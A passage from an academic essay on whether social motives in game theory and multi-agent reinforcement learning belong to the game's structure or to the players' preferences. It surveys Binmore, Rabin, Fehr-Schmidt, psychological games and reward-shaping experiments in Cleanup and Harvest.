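McKee and colleagues recount that the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut drew a similar distinction in the 1970s. A game's given matrix holds the payoffs that the rules set, while its effective matrix holds the same outcomes as a player values them. The player's outcome transformation turns the given matrix into the effective one. If the given payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation dominates for a player who cares only about the other's payoff. A competitive player, who wants the largest possible lead, values matching the other's choice at 0, defecting on a cooperator at 5 and cooperating with a defector at −5. Defection therefore dominates, and by a wider margin than for a selfish player.

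Economists who study fairness sometimes start with a material game, which gives each player a material payoff, and add a second function that describes what each player cares about. The result, called a motivational game, still includes the material payoffs, just as Weibull's triple still includes $\gamma$.

| | Set by the situation | Added by the player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | Game protocol | Preferences over plays | Game |
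| Kelley and Thibaut | Given matrix | Outcome transformation | Effective matrix |
| Economics of fairness | Material game | Motivation function | Motivational game |
| Reward-shaped learning | Rules and extrinsic rewards | Other-regarding term | Effective game |

All of these schemes represent structure and motive separately. If the training reward represents the agent's preferences (premise 5), then adding an other-regarding term to it changes $\pi$ but not $\Phi$ or $\gamma$.

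Weibull's $\pi$ ranks the plays of one protocol and is undefined for any other, so it is not quite a motive. An outcome transformation such as "count the other player's reward as much as your own" applies to any matrix, so an agent can use the same one in different situations. The motive is the rule that generates a ranking for each protocol, and $\pi$ is the ranking it generates for one of them.

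Such a rule can also refer to other players' satisfaction instead of their material gains. In *Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison, 2011), each player starts with a base payoff $v_i$, the utility the outcome would have for someone who had not yet thought about anyone else. The players then take account of each other's utility, which already includes their concern for one another. In the simplest two-player version, where both have the same degree of concern $b$, between 0 and 1, this gives

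$$u_i = v_i + b\,u_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad u_i = \frac{v_i + b\,v_j}{1-b^2}$$

Because the denominator is the same for every outcome, these players choose exactly as they would if each added $b$ times the other's base payoff to its own. Nobody could tell from their choices which kind of concern they had. With $b = 2$ and base payoffs of 1, each player's pleasure at the other's pleasure grows without limit, and Jamison's definition excludes such cases.

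### Binmore's case for putting everything in the payoffs

Binmore has argued since the 1990s that payoffs should already reflect whatever the players care about. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) explains that game theorists assume nothing about people's motives except that they pursue their goals consistently. An economist assigns a larger payoff to defecting on a cooperator than to mutual cooperation because the player would defect if it knew the other had cooperated. Mutual defection gets a larger payoff than the sucker's payoff because the player would also defect if it knew the other had defected. It follows from this description of the game that the player should defect without needing to know what the other will do. Binmore replies to the complaint that this is a mere tautology by pointing out that 2 + 2 = 4 is one too.

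Binmore grants that people in a prisoner's dilemma would be better off if they cared more about each other, but he describes this as assigning them "new payoffs". *Game Theory* makes the point more sharply: if Alice would not defect on a partner she knew to be cooperating, she isn't playing the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who each care about the other's stakes as much as their own, and who cooperate for stakes of 5, 3, 1 and 0, are therefore no counterexample to the theory, because they are correctly playing a game in which cooperation dominates. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore still calls the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious.

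This policy prevents an analyst from counting sympathy twice, for example by including equal concern in the payoffs, so that T and S are both 2.5, and then arguing that the players' sympathy for each other gives them a further reason to cooperate. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, disagrees with Binmore about much else but accepts that one should first model the game, including everything that could motivate the players, and then analyse it without changing the payoffs again.

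Binmore's usage also makes clear that a prisoner's dilemma doesn't require selfish players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people who rationally pursue any goals may all achieve less than if they had not. *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* examines partial altruists, who each want money for themselves and satisfaction for the other.

A simpler example has two players who can each give or keep, where a gift costs the giver 3 and is worth 1 to the receiver. Selfish players both keep, and each gets 0. Suppose instead that each player cares only about the other's reward. Giving always raises the other's reward by 1, so both give, and each ends up with −2. Each would have preferred that both keep, since the other would then have got 0. The players' altruism has created a dilemma that the material game did not have. Giving takes the role of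 defection, and the effective payoffs for T, R, P and S are 1, 0, −2 and −3.

### Replies from Lehtinen, Hausman and Sen

Lehtinen agrees that players in a true prisoner's dilemma should defect, but he disputes Binmore's account of where the payoffs come from. Binmore wants to derive them from choices, but a player in a game never chooses among outcomes, because the outcome also depends on what others do.

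In one of Lehtinen's examples, player 1 goes left or right and player 2 then picks one of two endings. After left, player 2 will pick an ending worth 2 to player 1. After right, player 2 could pick an ending worth 3 to player 1 but will pick one worth 0, so player 1 sensibly goes left. An observer who read this choice as a ranking of endings would wrongly conclude that player 1 prefers the ending worth 2 to the one worth 3.

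Lehtinen takes another example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Darcy can propose to Elizabeth, and he would rather she accepted than refused. None of his choices could reveal this preference, because Elizabeth decides whether to accept.

Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, makes a similar point about the dilemma itself. Each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates, but can choose only its own action. Hausman concludes that preferences are states of mind that, together with beliefs, explain choices, and that the payoffs in a game represent a player's total evaluation of each outcome. In a game played once, the bonus of 10 for a partner's cooperation raises a player's evaluation of some outcomes, but it cannot be inferred from the player's choices.

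Binmore can answer this, because he also describes payoffs by what players would choose if they faced the outcomes in an individual decision. Lehtinen considers this a sensible account of what payoffs mean. But starting from choices was attractive because they could be observed, and nobody observes a hypothetical choice. Lehtinen quotes Hausman making the same complaint.

Amartya Sen raised a different objection to the idea with the example of a polite guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but declines the last one. The guest seems to prefer an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple. Binmore's remedy is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that taking the last apple and being thought rude is a different outcome from having an apple. Lehtinen replies that only someone who already knows about table manners could make this correction. He understands Sen to mean that choices don't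 identify preferences without some assumption about what the chooser had in mind.

The same problem arises with the last apple in a patch of Commons Harvest. A lone harvester, an agent with an other-regarding reward and an unskilled agent may all leave it uneaten. An observer who knew only which apples each agent ate could find a payoff function that fits the behaviour of any of them. Northcott and Alexandrova make the general objection that economists define utility so thinly that almost anything could count as maximising it.

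Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, criticises economists who explain cooperation by social preferences. He doesn't deny that such preferences exist, and thinks most people will make small sacrifices for strangers. But with enough parameters an economist can fit a utility function to any behaviour, so Binmore asks whether a function fitted in one game predicts what people do in another, and he knows of no case where it has.

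Binmore's main evidence is that behaviour changes while the protocol stays the same. Slightly more than half of newcomers cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played for money, but after about ten trials only about 10% still do. He suspects that newcomers follow a social norm that works well in the repeated dealings of everyday life. He cites the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who had members of the Orma, an East African people, play a public goods game. They contributed generously, and her assistants had immediately recognised the game as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for village projects. Villagers who fail to contribute to a real *harambee* face penalties. If Ensminger is right, the structure of the real *harambee* explains the players' generosity better than a taste for giving does.

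Any account of motives in terms of layers should adopt Binmore's test, because a transformation that has to be refitted for each protocol only summarizes what people did under that protocol.

Binmore's quarrel with Lehtinen, Hausman and Sen has little bearing on premise 2, because they disagree about how anyone could know the payoffs. Two altruists follow the same protocol as two egoists but play a different game, so whether they are "in the same dilemma" depends on which layer "dilemma" refers to. Binmore is right that a prediction needs the whole game, since Weibull's bargaining protocol alone is compatible with all three plays, but his critics are also right that the players' preferences are a further fact, which neither the rules nor the observed choices can settle. The game that Peysakhovich and Lerer kept constant was the protocol, whereas Garrido-Merchán's "different game" refers to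 all three layers.

Premise 2 is therefore true of games but false of protocols, and the sceptic's argument requires it to be true of both. "The agents were kinder" describes a change in $\pi$ with $\Phi$ and $\gamma$ fixed, whereas "the situation was different" describes a change in $\Phi$ or $\gamma$. These are different changes, even though either one produces a new game. The sceptic can still fall back on premise 4 and deny that anyone could tell from the reward formula which change occurred.

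Separating the layers also helps describe agents whose concern weight is only 0.1, which have new payoffs but play like selfish agents. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this weight leaves the payoffs in the same order. Hausman's payoffs represent only this order, so by his definition these agents are still playing the original game, but by Weibull's full definition they are playing a new one because their preferences over lotteries have shifted slightly.

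### Social value orientation as a reward

In 2020 McKee and colleagues brought Kelley and Thibaut's distinction into reinforcement learning. The extrinsic reward corresponds to the given matrix and the training reward to the effective one. They connected the two using social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. Psychologists express it as an angle: 0° for someone who cares only about their own outcomes, 90° for someone who cares only about other people's, and 45° for someone who weighs both equally.

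During play, the program compares an agent's recent reward, $r_i$, with the average for the other agents, $\bar r_{-i}$, and expresses the comparison as a reward angle. The agent's training reward is its extrinsic reward minus a penalty for the distance between this angle and its own target:

$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\big|$$

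Here $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is the target angle and $w$ sets the size of the penalty. If an agent has received 4 and the others have averaged 2, the reward angle is about 27°, which is 18° from a target of 45° and 63° from a target of 90°.

Although both are called "altruistic", this reward differs from the weighted sum $(1-\alpha)r_i + \alpha r_j$. The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so rewards of 40 and 20 give the same angle as 4 and 2. An agent with a target of 45° is therefore penalized for unequal shares, whether the others get more or less than it does, but not for a small total. Even with a target of 90°, an agent's reward still includes all of its own extrinsic reward.

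McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each 1,000-step episode. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest in which the patches are too far apart to reseed each other. For each game they trained 12 populations in which every agent had the same target, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They trained another 80 in which the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. Equality in the table runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same.

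| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All prosocial (45°) | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

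The collective return is the group's total extrinsic reward. Training rewards would not have worked as a common measure, because agents with different targets would receive different training rewards for the same episode. McKee and colleagues therefore varied the agents' preferences and used the material game's rewards to compare results, which they could do only because the preferences are separate from the game.

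Altruistic populations collected more than two and a half times as much as selfish ones in HarvestPatch. In Cleanup, the selfish and prosocial populations earned almost nothing. The comparison somewhat favors the altruists, because McKee and colleagues chose $w$ for each game by trying several values on altruistic populations and keeping the one with the highest return.

In the all-altruist populations, most agents did the prosocial work and a few collected most of the reward, an imbalance that appears in the equality scores but not in the totals. Every agent wanted the apples to go to the others, but some agents had to eat them. McKee and colleagues quote Kelley and Thibaut's earlier observation that when one person already acts for the other's benefit, the other often does better to pursue their own given outcomes than to return the favour. The two givers who each ended up with −2 are an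 example. In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned more than three times as much as the all-altruist ones and shared the reward far more evenly. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned less than the all-altruist ones but again shared the reward more evenly.

An agent in an altruistic population has different partners as well as a different target, so comparing whole populations can't separate the two effects. McKee and colleagues also compared agents within one successful mixed population for each game, where all the agents played under the same protocol and drew their partners from the same pool. Over 100 episodes of HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept farther from other agents. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and tended to set off for the river while they could still see more apples.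 All the agents were somewhat more selfish than their targets implied, but the differences between them are good evidence that preferences can produce restraint while the game's structure stays the same.

The 2020 experiments are now an early reference point. Previous studies had mostly given every agent the same degree of concern, and the main novelty was to let it vary. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, then separated two things that a single angle combines, namely how much an agent cares about others and how much it dislikes unequal shares. For two agents and positive returns, their reward amounts to

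$$u_i = \big[(1-\alpha)\,R_i^{\rho} + \alpha\,R_j^{\rho}\big]^{1/\rho}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the agents' total future rewards. Wei and colleagues used totals because agents rarely eat at the same moment, so a comparison of rewards at a single step would nearly always look unequal. With $\rho = 1$ the formula is the ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of $\rho$ count inequality against an outcome. At $\alpha = 0.5$, returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5 if $\rho = 1$ but only 1.8 if $\rho = -1$, whereas returns of 5 and 5 are worth 5 in both cases.

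In Cleanup and Harvest, agents with this reward earned more in total and shared it more equally than ordinary learners or agents averse only to inequality. According to Wei and colleagues, the altruistic part of the reward led agents to contribute to the public good, and the fairness part made their cooperation mutual.

Work from 2026 has moved towards exact conditions for cooperation. The logarithmic reward that Xu and colleagues proposed that year ranks certain outcomes in the same order as Wei and colleagues' formula when $\rho$ approaches 0, with $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Hashidate's individual weights, like those of McKee and colleagues, allow mixed groups, but in matrix games researchers can calculate the thresholds instead of estimating them from training runs.

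## Social motives that do not fit a fixed payoff table

People care about more than who gets what. They may also care about how an outcome came about, what others meant by their choices, or what others expected of them. A designer can also reward an agent for how other agents react to it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, survey such motives and conclude that ordinary game theory can handle altruism and a dislike of inequality, but not guilt, reciprocity or concern for one's image. Their conclusion conflicts with the sceptic's premise 3, that a payoff term can express any social motive, not just concern for another player's reward.

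### Unequal outcomes

The best-known model of a dislike of inequality dates from 1999 and comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players, it is

$$u_i = r_i - \delta_i \max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \beta_i \max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is player $i$'s aversion to being behind and $\beta_i$ its aversion to being ahead. In larger groups, each player averages these losses over all the others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that a player dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that $0 \le \beta_i < 1$. A player with $\beta_i = 0.5$ who is ahead doesn't mind whether it keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. A player with $\delta_i = 4$ who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other lose $1.25.

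The formula gives each player a concern weight that changes with the outcome. A player who is ahead has a weight of $\beta_i$, while one who is behind has a weight of $-\delta_i$ and so gains from the other's losses.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, inequity aversion changes T to $5 - 5\beta$ and S to $-5\delta$, and leaves the payoffs for equal outcomes unchanged. If both parameters are 0.5, T is 2.5 and S is −2.5. This removes greed, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, but raises fear, the gain from defecting on a defector, from 1 to 3.5. The effective game is therefore a Stag Hunt, whereas a fixed concern weight turned the same matrix into Chicken. Inequity aversion never makes cooperation dominant here, because it can only increase fear. The result is still an ordinary payoff table, as premise 3 requires.

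### Inequality over time

Because agents in a Markov game rarely eat at the same moment, Hughes and colleagues gave each agent a smoothed reward, or trace, that rises when the agent eats and then fades:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how fast the trace fades. The training reward is the extrinsic reward minus the Fehr-Schmidt penalties, which are calculated from traces instead of payoffs.

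Suppose there are five agents, $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9 and $\delta$ is 5, the value that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. If one neighbour ate an apple a step ago and nobody else has eaten, an agent's reward at the current step falls by about 1.13. If the neighbour ate it ten steps ago, the reward falls by about 0.44. The apples and agents could be in the same places in both cases, and everyone could be taking the same actions. The reward in a Markov game may depend only on the current state and actions, so this reward doesn't fit the definition.

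Adding the traces to the state makes the game a Markov game again, because each new trace depends only on the old one and the latest reward. Hughes and colleagues also let agents observe everyone's trace, so their method changes the agents' information, which is part of the game's structure, as well as their rewards. To isolate the effect of inequity aversion, an experimenter would have to show the traces to selfish agents too.

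In Cleanup, agents that disliked being ahead cleaned the river more and earned more as a group, provided enough of them had this aversion. In Harvest, aversion to being behind worked better, and one such agent among five was enough to help. Agents in these games can fine each other, and Hughes and colleagues found that agents averse to being behind fined defectors at about the time of the defection. The other four agents still maximised only their own extrinsic reward, but the fifth agent's motive was part of the situation they faced.

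A more elaborate comparison requires a longer record. *Fairness over Equality* considers agents with unequal opportunities. In that setting, penalties for raw differences can punish an agent that is fully cooperating and encourage a poorer one to defect to close the gap. The paper instead measures each agent's trace against the lowest and highest values that agent has reached so far, so the state must also include those two values for every agent.

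### What the other player could have done

Some motives depend on options that nobody took. Weibull cites experiments by Falk and colleagues on a bargaining game much like his own, in which a proposer offers either an even split or 10%. Responders' willingness to reject a low offer depended on the proposer's alternative. Weibull infers that more people would prefer to accept 10% if the proposer's alternative were to offer nothing instead of an even split.

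Each version of the game still has a fixed ranking of plays, so this motive fits within Weibull's layers. But an analyst can no longer study the responder's decision separately from the rest of the game. Weibull guesses that most people would take the 10% if the game began at that decision and the proposer had made no choice.

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, turned this idea into a formula. To measure how kind player $j$ is to player $i$, hold fixed what $j$ expects $i$ to do, and list the payoffs that $j$ could give $i$. The equitable payoff, $r_i^{e}$, is halfway between the highest and lowest on the list, ignoring options that are wasteful because another would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Kindness is then

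$$f_j = \frac{r_i - r_i^{e}}{r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}}$$

where the maximum and minimum cover all of $j$'s options. If they are equal, $j$ has no influence over $i$'s payoff and the kindness is zero. Player $i$ maximises

$$u_i = r_i + \tilde f_j\,(1 + f_i)$$

where $\tilde f_j$ is how kind $i$ believes $j$ is being. Player $i$ gains by returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm.

Rabin applies this to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in the ratio 6, 4, 1 and 0. Suppose the stakes are small, so that T, R, P and S are 1.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If both players expect cooperation, $j$ gives $i$ 0.8 when it could have given 0, which is a kindness of 0.5. Player $i$ then cooperates, because cooperating is worth 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.55 and defecting is worth 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.45.

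If $j$ no longer has the option to defect, its cooperation does $i$ no favour, so its kindness is zero. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 to $i$ and defecting 1.2, so $i$ defects. Mutual cooperation gives the same material payoffs in both games, but it is worth 1.55 to $i$ when $j$ could have defected and only 0.8 when it could not.

This example alone doesn't refute premise 3. In Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, cooperation has a kindness of 0.5 and defection −0.5, whatever the players expect of each other. A fixed Stag Hunt table with T = 1.45, R = 1.55, P = −0.05 and S = −0.75 therefore reproduces the players' preferences exactly. The game without $j$'s option to defect needs a different table.

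### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

Rabin argues against payoff tables using another game, in which an opera fan and a boxing fan must each choose an event without consulting the other. Suppose each player gets 1 if both go to that player's favourite, 0.5 if both go to the other's favourite, and 0 if they go to different events.

The opera fan expects the boxing fan to go to the boxing. If the opera fan thinks the boxing fan hopes to meet there, the choice is neither kind nor unkind. But the boxing fan might expect the opera fan to be at the opera and go to the boxing anyway. That would be hostile, with a kindness of −1, because it would leave both with nothing when they could have met.

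| What the opera fan thinks the boxing fan expects | Value to the opera fan of going to the boxing | Value of going to the opera | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To meet at the boxing | 0.5 | 0 | Boxing |
| That the opera fan will be at the opera | −0.5 | 0 | Opera |

In both rows, the boxing fan and the other person meet at the boxing match. Meeting there is worth 0.5 in one row and −0.5 in the other, so no single number in a payoff table can represent both values.

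Rabin built on the theory of psychological games, which Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced in 1989. In an ordinary game, a player's utility is a function $u_i(z)$ of the completed play $z$. In a psychological game, the utility is $u_i(z, \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ contains the player's beliefs about what the others will do, what they believe, and so on. In equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct.

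*Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2020) gives an example with a single decision-maker, who would rather be timid than bold but doesn't want to disappoint a friend who expects boldness. If $q$ is the probability that the person thinks the friend assigns to boldness, being bold is worth $2 - q$ and being timid is worth $3(1 - q)$. At $q = 0$, when the person thinks the friend expects timidity, being timid is better by 3 to 2. At $q = 1$, being bold is better by 1 to 0, so both choices are equilibria. With a fixed table, a lone decision-maker could have two best choices only if they were equally good. Here each value of $q$ has its own table, and the players' expectations determine which one applies.

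Beliefs can also change during play, and payoffs can change with them. The 1989 theory allowed utilities to depend only on beliefs that players held before the game began. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) removed that restriction. In its example, Ann decides whether to trust Bob, who can then share or grab. Sharing is worth 2 to Bob. Grabbing is worth $4 - 5q$, where $q$ is his estimate of the probability Ann gave to his sharing. The more he thinks she expected him to share, the guiltier he feels about grabbing. Ann would trust Bob only if she thought he was at least 50% likely to share. When she trusts him, he can therefore infer that $q$ is at least 0.5 and that grabbing is worth at most 1.5, so he shares.

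Even information that arrives after the last move can matter. The 2020 survey describes a model by Bernheim in which people choose how bright their clothes should be. They care about their own taste but also want others to think it is fashionable. Everyone may dress alike if tastes stay private, but people wear what they like if their tastes will become known anyway. In an ordinary game, such information never changes the prediction, so this feature of the structure matters only because of the players' motives.

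### Rewards for influencing others

In reinforcement learning, a reward can depend directly on another agent's policy. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others do. Agent $k$'s training reward is a weighted sum of its extrinsic reward and

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\,p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j)\Big]$$

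The first distribution gives agent $j$'s action probabilities after $j$ sees what $k$ actually did, where $s_j$ is what $j$ observes. The second averages $j$'s probabilities over the actions $\tilde a_k$ that $k$ might have taken. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the distributions are and is zero if they match.

Suppose agent $k$ moves or stays still with equal probability. Agent $j$ heads for the orchard 90% of the time if $k$ moves and 10% of the time if $k$ stays, which averages 50%. $k$ then earns an influence reward of about 0.37 for moving. If $j$ later learns to ignore $k$ and heads for the orchard half the time, $k$ earns nothing for the same move in the same state. $k$ also earns nothing if it always moves, because $j$'s average response is then the same as its response to that move. The reward therefore depends on both agents' policies, so a table of states and actions cannot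 represent it.

Agents with this reward earned more as a group than ordinary learners in both Cleanup and Harvest. In one episode of Cleanup, an influencer moved only to pursue an apple, so its movements signaled to another agent that there were apples outside that agent's view.

The influence reward is not other-regarding by the definition used here, because it doesn't depend on what others receive. An agent could earn it by influencing others in ways that harm them, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge. In a second experiment, they therefore let agents send messages and used the influence reward to train only the messages. Listeners chose their actions to maximise extrinsic reward alone, so they had reason to respond only to useful messages. Agents that responded more to messages also tended to collect more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. In Cleanup, the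 messages worked best when their training gave no weight to extrinsic reward. This training gave senders no incentive to help anyone, but their messages plausibly helped because listeners were free to ignore them.

Jaques and colleagues first computed the influence reward from the other agents' actual policies. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and calculated its own influence from those predictions. The later version comes close to a psychological game, because the reward depends on what the agent believes about the others.

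### What it costs to enlarge the game

A sceptic can reply that these games only need a richer description. If a reward depends on something the state omits, the modeller can add it to the state, as Hughes and colleagues did with the traces.

| Motive | What payoffs depend on besides the current state and actions |
|---|---|
| Inequity aversion in a game played once | Nothing |
| Inequity aversion in a Markov game | A running record of each agent's rewards |
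| Inequity aversion relative to each agent's own range | The same record, with each agent's lowest and highest values so far |
| Guilt, or reciprocity towards intentions | Players' beliefs about one another's choices and beliefs |
| Social influence | The other agents' policies and memories, and the agent's own policy |

The first three rows are harmless to the sceptic, because a scorekeeper who knew nothing about the agents could keep the record.

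Game theorists usually model players' beliefs with types, which John Harsanyi introduced for games where players are unsure about each other. A player's type contains private facts, such as how much an item at auction is worth to that player, and beliefs about the other players' types. Bjorndahl and colleagues show that types can capture some social motives, such as those of a student who is willing to guess an answer only if a classmate doesn't know it either. But types cannot capture a wish to surprise someone, because they contain beliefs about other players' types, not about their actions.

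Bjorndahl and colleagues give each type an intended action, which may differ from the action the player actually takes. Players can then have beliefs about intentions, and payoffs can depend on those beliefs. They prove that this framework reproduces the equilibria of the 1989 psychological games. It needs only a few types to do so. However, some games in the framework have no equilibrium, even when players can randomise. For example, if one player wants to do what the other considers impossible, and the other always knows the first player's intention, the first player has a reason to abandon any intention they form.

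Rabin mentions another fix, by Van Kolpin, that makes the choice of beliefs part of each player's strategy. This restores ordinary game theory, but treats an expectation as something a player chooses. Weibull considers using types to describe players whose preferences depend on each other's preferences. He warns that the resulting game might have many equilibria, be too abstract for people to say what they prefer in it, and have to be enlarged endlessly.

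These repairs also make payoffs depend on beliefs about how people will play. Battigalli and Dufwenberg explain in their 2009 paper that the beliefs in Harsanyi's games are about facts such as tastes and abilities, and that the modeller specifies them in advance. In a psychological game, the beliefs are about the play itself, so the modeller has to work out the play to know the payoffs at each ending.

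The influence reward needs the largest addition to the game. Jaques and colleagues note that an exact calculation must account for the other agent's internal memory as well as its observations. For a fixed rule to give the reward throughout training, the state would also have to include the current weights of the other agents' neural networks, and the rules for moving between states would have to include those agents' learning algorithms. Replacing one agent with another would then change the game's state and perhaps its rules. These additions therefore cannot be part of the game's structure, which consists of the features that stay the same when agents are replaced.

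Premise 3 is therefore false if payoffs may depend only on the environment's states and the agents' actions. It is much easier to defend if payoffs may also depend on beliefs and policies, but then the "different game" includes a description of the agents, and the sceptic can't use it to explain restraint without mentioning what the agents are like. Weighted sums and inequality penalties avoid this problem because they depend only on rewards the environment has already given, so the sceptic can still argue that the same formulas could be rules of the environment.

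## One reward formula read as a preference or as a contract

Suppose two agents in Commons Harvest each train on 70% of their own reward and 30% of the other's. This can be read as the agents caring about each other, with a concern weight of 0.3, or as a contract to hand over 30% of whatever they earn. Researchers have published both descriptions. The sceptic's premise 4, that the same term could equally be a rule of the environment, relies on this ambiguity.

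### The same shares under two names

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) describe a contract. Before the game starts, each of $n$ players agrees to keep a share $s$ of its reward and to divide the rest equally among the others. Player $i$ then receives

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

With two players, this is the familiar mixture with $\alpha = 1-s$. Their example is a village whose members are tempted to overuse a shared forest. If the villagers agree to donate part of the wood they cut, each gains less from cutting and also has a stake in what the others will cut in future. The villagers need a currency that they all value equally and a way to make the agreement binding, such as a court or a computer program that pays out automatically, but they don't have to like each other.

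Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, also has agents share rewards, but calls the shares social preferences. At the start of each episode, Baker splits the agents into random groups, draws random weights within each group, and scales them so that each agent's weights add up to 1. An agent that draws 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for its only partner trains on 75% of its own reward and 25% of its partner's. Each agent sees the weights with random noise added, and some agents get more noise than others, so an agent may have to infer from its partner's behaviour whether that partner is a friend.

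Training is the same under either description. In the opening example, a neighbour's apple adds 0.3 to an agent's training reward, whether the designer calls this pleasure at the neighbour's meal or a payment from the neighbour. In their 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues chose $s$, lowered it in stages and trained the agents on the resulting reward, without the agents agreeing to any contract. The researchers also introduced the contract in the language of preferences, explaining that agents need enough motivation to care about others.

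There is one mathematical difference. In the 2023 paper, which also allows unequal shares, the shares that each player keeps and gives away must add up to 1, so the total reward stays the same. Baker instead scales the weights that each agent puts on everyone's rewards, which can change the total. Suppose one agent gives 75% weight to its own reward and 25% to its partner's, while the partner weighs both equally. If the first agent earns 4 and the partner earns 0, their training rewards are 3 and 2. These add up to 5, but a contract can only redistribute the 4 that the players earned.

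A contract could still produce the same choices as these preferences by keeping the ratios and reducing the shares, but the environment would need a way to transfer the rewards. The first agent could receive 60% of its own reward and 20% of its partner's, and the partner could receive 40% of each. This leaves 40% of the partner's reward, which would have to go to a third party. Willis and colleagues propose a fictitious player, the "lawyer", to hold such excess rewards.

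### When only one agent shares

The difference between caring and being paid is easiest to see when only one agent's reward contains the other's. Suppose agent 1 is an altruist that adds a share $\rho$ of agent 2's extrinsic reward to its own, while agent 2 is selfish. Alternatively, suppose both are selfish and agent 2 has to hand over the share $\rho$. Their training rewards are

$$\text{preference:}\quad r_1+\rho\, r_2 \ \text{ and }\ r_2 \qquad\qquad \text{contract:}\quad r_1+\rho\, r_2 \ \text{ and }\ (1-\rho)\,r_2$$

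Agent 1 maximises the same quantity in both cases. Agent 2's reward under the contract is its original reward multiplied by $1-\rho$, which doesn't change its ranking of outcomes as long as $\rho$ is below 1. Both agents therefore have the same best responses in the two games, so the equilibria are also the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, let $\rho$ be 0.5. Agent 2 defects whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 then gets 2.5 by cooperating (its own 0 plus half of agent 2's 5) and 1.5 by defecting (its own 1 plus half of agent 2's 1), so it cooperates.

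| | Agent 1's training reward | Agent 2's training reward | What agent 1 holds afterwards | What agent 2 holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cares about agent 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent 2 hands over half | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Neither an observer who saw only the moves nor agent 1's learning algorithm could tell the rows apart, but agent 2 ends up with half as much under the contract. The formula for one agent's reward does not specify what the other agent has given up.

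Symmetrical sharing can hide this difference. If both agents share half and both cooperate, each earns 3 and, under a contract, pays out 1.5 and receives 1.5, ending up with 3, as two altruists would. The two readings give different outcomes only when the agents earn different amounts. If one defects on the other, two altruists end up with 5 and 0, while two parties to a contract end up with 2.5 each. The training rewards are 2.5 for both agents on either reading.

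### Where the agent ends

Reinforcement learning theory begins by dividing the world into an agent and an environment. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. A robot's motors and an animal's muscles therefore lie outside the agent. So does the computation of reward, even if it happens inside the body, because the reward defines the agent's task.

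This rule places every source of reward in the environment, including hunger, concern for a neighbour and a contract with a neighbour, so it cannot distinguish altruists from people bound by a contract. The same chapter also treats having a goal as nothing more than maximising reward, which means the agent's goal comes from outside the agent. That is harmless as an engineering convention, but it does not help us decide whose motive the goal is.

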